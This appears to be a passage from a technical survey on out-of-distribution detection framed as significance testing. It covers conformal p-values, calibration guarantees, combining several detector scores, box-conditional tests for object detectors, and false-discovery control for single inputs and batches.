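Zhang and Wischik do not settle how well one stand-in can work for many out-distributions. They note that real images from other sources have worked better than altered ID images, and suggest this is because the real images more closely resemble the test data. The same concern applies to outlier exposure.

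An explicit stand-in does have the advantage that a designer can often draw samples from it and check whether they look like the inputs the detector should catch. Zhang and Wischik knew of no work on what samples from the classifier-based stand-in (the last row of the table) would look like.

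## Detection as a significance test: what false-alarm control guarantees

Any detector needs a threshold as well as a score. Significance testing sets the threshold to limit false alarms, without needing a model of the ID data or any OOD examples. It gives no comparable guarantee about missed detections.

### The single-input test

*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the test for a single input x. The null hypothesis is again that x came from P, but the alternative is now any other distribution rather than a particular Q. The designer chooses a test statistic T(x) and a threshold γ. The detector flags every input with T(x) ≤ γ, and these inputs make up the rejection region.

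The test can use any score from the earlier sections as its statistic, whether the score comes from features, logits or a density. Zhu and colleagues mainly use the energy score, after limiting each feature to the range that is common on training images. Limiting the features changes the statistic but not the form of the test.

In practice, the designer has to set the threshold from a limited number of ID scores. Conformal p-values allow for this exactly.

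### Conformal p-values

A p-value is the probability that an ID input would score as low as the observed input, or lower. Calculating it directly requires the distribution of ID scores, which is unknown. A conformal p-value uses a count instead. The designer sets aside n ID inputs that played no part in building the score, called the calibration set, and computes

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new input's score) / (n + 1).

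If 10 of 999 calibration scores are at or below the new score, p is 11/1,000, or 0.011. The test flags the input at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

The proof assumes that the calibration inputs and a new ID input are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if they are reordered. Independent draws from P meet this condition. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the lowest) to n + 1, and the p-value is this rank divided by n + 1. With n = 999, p is at most 0.05 exactly when the new score is among the 50 lowest of 1,000, which has a probability of 5%. In general, an ID input has p ≤ α with probability ⌊(n + 1)α⌋/(n + 1), which is never more than α (the brackets mean rounding down). Ties can only make false alarms rarer.

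The proof holds for any score and any score distribution, but it requires calibration inputs that are like future ID inputs. A network is often more confident about images it trained on, so calibrating on those images would make new ID images look suspicious. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) offers conformal p-values because heuristic thresholds carry no formal guarantee, and it runs its final calibration only after the network is fixed.

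The guarantee also fails if the ID source changes, for example when a camera lens gets dirty. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) discusses a correction that gives more weight to calibration inputs of kinds that have become more common. This requires knowing or estimating how much more common they have become.

### The guarantee for one calibration set

The 5% limit averages over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs, but an engineer usually has one calibration set and uses it for every later input. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that, if the scores are continuous, the false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets according to a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋.

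With 999 calibration scores and α = 5%, the actual false-alarm rate is between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets. With 99 scores, about one calibration set in 40 gives a rate above 10%.

Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values to give a stronger guarantee. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, over the draw of the calibration set, the false-alarm rate stays within its limit at every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration scores, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. These larger p-values reduce both false alarms and detections.

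### Combining several scores

Since each score misses some out-distributions, a designer may want to use several. But running a separate test for each causes too many false alarms. If eleven independent scores each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, 43% of ID inputs will trigger at least one false alarm.

Adding the scores avoids this but can cancel the signal. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two independent scores that are standard normal for ID inputs. Suppose an out-distribution lowers the first score by 1 and raises the second by 1. The sum has the same distribution as for ID inputs, so at a false-alarm rate of 5% its power is also 5%. Testing the scores separately, with stricter thresholds to keep the overall rate at 5%, gives a power of about 17%. But if both scores fall by 1, the sum has a power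 of 41% and the separate tests 32%, so which method is better again depends on Q.

Magesh and colleagues compute a conformal p-value for each of K scores and sort them from smallest to largest. Their test flags the input if, for any i, the i-th smallest p-value is at most

α i / [K (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)].

The sum of fractions accounts for any dependence between the scores, which all come from the same input. The constant ε allows for chance variation in the calibration set. If that set is large enough, the false-alarm rate is at most α with a probability the designer chooses in advance. These corrections make the threshold strict. With eleven scores, α = 10% and ε = 1, one score can trigger an alarm on its own only if its p-value is 0.0015 or less.

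They tested the method on CIFAR-10 classifiers, using house numbers and three other image collections as OOD data. The table shows the range of power across the four collections at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Score | ResNet-34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, next-to-last layer | 82.8–91.0% | 82.8–93.0% |
| GRAM | 92.3–96.0% | 80.0–90.0% |
| Energy score | 73.2–81.2% | 42.4–96.9% |
| All combined | 97.0–98.0% | 94.6–97.8% |

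The combination had the highest worst-case power on both networks, but it used Mahalanobis scores from several layers, while the Mahalanobis detector in the table used only one layer. On the ResNet-34, combining only the Mahalanobis scores from five layers came within half a percentage point of the full combination on three of the four collections. On the fourth, house numbers, adding the other scores raised the power from 87.9% to 97.1%. These 2022 results are also little evidence about how well the detectors find new classes from the same source, because the test data didn't include any.

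Later methods combine scores in other ways. *DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computes p-values from seven networks and estimates for how many of them the input is ID. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average FPR@95 from 11.1% for the best single network to 3.3%. The paper supports the method's control of false alarms with experiments rather than a proof. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) studied 28 scores and found that some complement each other while others are redundant, so adding more scores doesn't always help.

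### When the null depends on the input

A detector with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% can have a much higher rate on some kinds of ID input. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) studies this in object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and assign it a known class. The null hypothesis is that the box contains an object of a known class. Scores for boxes that do contain one vary with the box's size and whether it touches the edge of the image.

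In their simplified example, half of the boxes are small and half are large, and higher scores mean more OOD. ID scores have a mean of 10 for small boxes and 0 for large ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. OOD scores are 2 higher in both groups. A single threshold with a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 10% of the small ID boxes and practically none of the large ones. It also misses every large OOD box, so its power is 38%. A separate threshold for each size keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% in both groups and raises the power to 64%. Comparing each box only with ID boxes of its own size raises the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.92.

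Lee and colleagues do the same with real boxes, dividing them into eight groups by four sizes and two kinds of edge contact. The earlier proof then applies within each group. They test this on PASCAL-VOC, which contains everyday photographs, and BDD100K, which contains driving scenes. The table gives the AUROC and, for an intended false-alarm rate of 5%, the lowest and highest actual rates among the groups.

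| ID boxes used for comparison | PASCAL-VOC AUROC | PASCAL-VOC false alarms | BDD100K AUROC | BDD100K false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.742 | 0.05–20.1% | 0.944 | 0–36.6% |
| Same size | 0.918 | 2.5–6.3% | 0.962 | 3.4–36.2% |
| Same size and edge contact | 0.918 | 0.8–7.4% | 0.959 | 2.6–5.3% |

With one null distribution for all boxes, more than a third of the ID boxes in one BDD100K group caused false alarms. Comparing each box with others of similar size hardly changed this, but also matching on edge contact fixed it. Some rates still exceed 5%, partly by chance. The comparison boxes also came from images the object detector had trained on, so exchangeability isn't guaranteed.

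Dividing the data leaves fewer calibration scores in each group. The two groups of the largest BDD100K boxes had only 68 and 97 scores, so their smallest possible p-values were above 0.01, and a test at the 1% level could never flag an input in either group.

Conditioning can also remove useful evidence. With another object detector on BDD100K, Lee and colleagues' full method had an AUROC of 0.944, while a single null distribution had 0.958. Only 2.7% of the ID boxes touched the edge of the image, compared with about a third of the OOD boxes, so edge contact was evidence that a box was OOD. The full method discards this evidence by comparing edge boxes only with each other. Whether that hurts detection on real roads depends on how often unfamiliar objects there touch the edge, which may be less than in this test.

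### Valid tests with little power

A score chosen at random, without looking at the input, gives valid p-values. At the 5% level it flags 5% of ID inputs and 5% of OOD inputs. Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that a rule that never flags anything also controls false alarms. Magesh and colleagues say that nobody can guarantee power without knowing something about the possible out-distributions, as the impossibility theorem implies.

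Lee and colleagues' experiments show how much detection can depend on the statistic, even when the argument for false-alarm control is the same. On PASCAL-VOC, their method had an average AUROC of 0.930 with features from the last layer before the layers built for the known classes, and 0.650 with features from a later layer.

Converting a score into a p-value doesn't change how it ranks inputs, except for creating some ties. The AUROC can change substantially only if the comparison group changes, as with the boxes.

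A good AUROC doesn't guarantee high power at a strict threshold either. Suppose one score puts half of the OOD inputs below every ID input and can't distinguish the other half from ID inputs. Under another score, ID and OOD inputs follow two bell curves of equal width. Both scores can have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first has a power of about 50% and the second about 9%. Hennhöfer and Preisach also found differences in power of tens of percentage points in simulations with equal AUROCs.

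### How many alarms are correct

Even a powerful test can produce mostly false alarms if OOD inputs are rare. If 1% of inputs are OOD and a test has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 60%, only about 11% of its alarms are correct.

For the same reason, a p-value of 0.011 doesn't mean the input has a 1.1% chance of being ID. Suppose ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions of equal variance, far enough apart to give a power of 60% at the 5% level. An input with a p-value of 0.011 then has an 11% chance of being OOD if 1% of inputs are OOD, and a 93% chance if half are. With a random score, the input's chance of being OOD would stay at 1% or 50%, whatever the p-value.

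A stricter threshold makes each alarm more likely to be correct but catches fewer OOD inputs. With the same bell curves and 1% of inputs OOD, a false-alarm rate of about 0.14% makes half of the alarms correct, but the power is only 14%. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate must be about 0.001%, which reduces the power to 0.9%. A conformal test at that level would also need about 100,000 calibration scores.

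Bates and colleagues set the threshold for a group of m inputs together, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. They prove that this limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are ID, to α. (The share counts as zero if the procedure flags nothing.) *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the actual share, rather than its average.

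The procedure can't make up for too little calibration data. In an example from Hennhöfer and Preisach, there are 1,000 calibration scores, 1,000 test inputs and a target false discovery rate of 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, which is low enough only if the procedure flags at least ten inputs together. If ten of the inputs are OOD, the procedure flags them all with a perfect score. If only five are, even a perfect score has a power of 3.1%, because the procedure can flag them only when some ID inputs also have very small p-values.

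### One input or a batch

A single input often gives too little evidence for a reliable decision. For the earlier pair of bell curves with means 0.5 apart, the best test at the 5% level has 13% power on one input. If a batch of inputs all come from the same source, a test on their average has about 47% power with 10 inputs and over 99.9% with 100. But if only one of the 100 is OOD, the power is about 5.5%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. Caron and colleagues' theorem about large batches doesn't cover such mixed batches.

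Bates and colleagues compared testing single inputs with testing batches of ten, on datasets with up to 40 numerical features. Batches that contained OOD inputs were half OOD. The target false discovery rate was 20% for single inputs and a stricter 10% for batches. The table gives the average power on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Single inputs | Single inputs, adjusted p-values | Batches of ten |
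|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98.1% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Credit card | 67.9% | 61.1% | 98.1% |
| Digits | 41.7% | 9.6% | 96.8% |
| Mammography | 17.6% | 5.9% | 59.9% |
| ALOI | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Testing inputs in batches greatly improved detection on most datasets, but not on ALOI, where individual scores contained almost no signal to combine. An alarm for a batch doesn't identify which of its inputs are OOD. As the middle column shows, the stronger guarantee for a single calibration set reduced detection slightly on Shuttle and severely on Digits.

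The p-values in a batch aren't independent, because they share a calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be too high, all the p-values tend to be too small. Fisher's method, a standard test that adds up the logarithms of the p-values, doesn't account for this dependence. Bates and colleagues prove that if the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, a Fisher test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%. They also give a correction.

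### The unstated alternative

The best argument for testing is that it uses the data an engineer is most likely to have. Engineers often have thousands of ID inputs but rarely have examples of everything a vehicle might meet. Without guessing about Q, they can promise a false-alarm rate, check it on new ID data and calculate how large a calibration set that rate requires.

The objection is that choosing a test statistic, like choosing any score, already involves a guess about the out-distribution, and the test result doesn't show that guess. A p-value of 0.011 looks the same whether it is computed from the energy score or from a density, although the two tests suit different out-distributions.

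False-alarm control is still worth keeping. Neyman and Pearson also fix the false-alarm rate first, then choose the test with the most power against a particular alternative Q. Conformal p-values control the false-alarm rate under weak assumptions, but the designer still has to find a test with good power.

*Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* (Liang, Sesia and Sun, 2022) uses OOD examples to reweight the p-values and to choose the most powerful score from a collection, while keeping the p-values valid. The examples represent the alternative the designer has in mind, and the designer can hold some back to measure the test's power against it. If the OOD inputs that arrive are unlike the examples, the limit on false alarms still holds, but the test's power may differ from the measured value.
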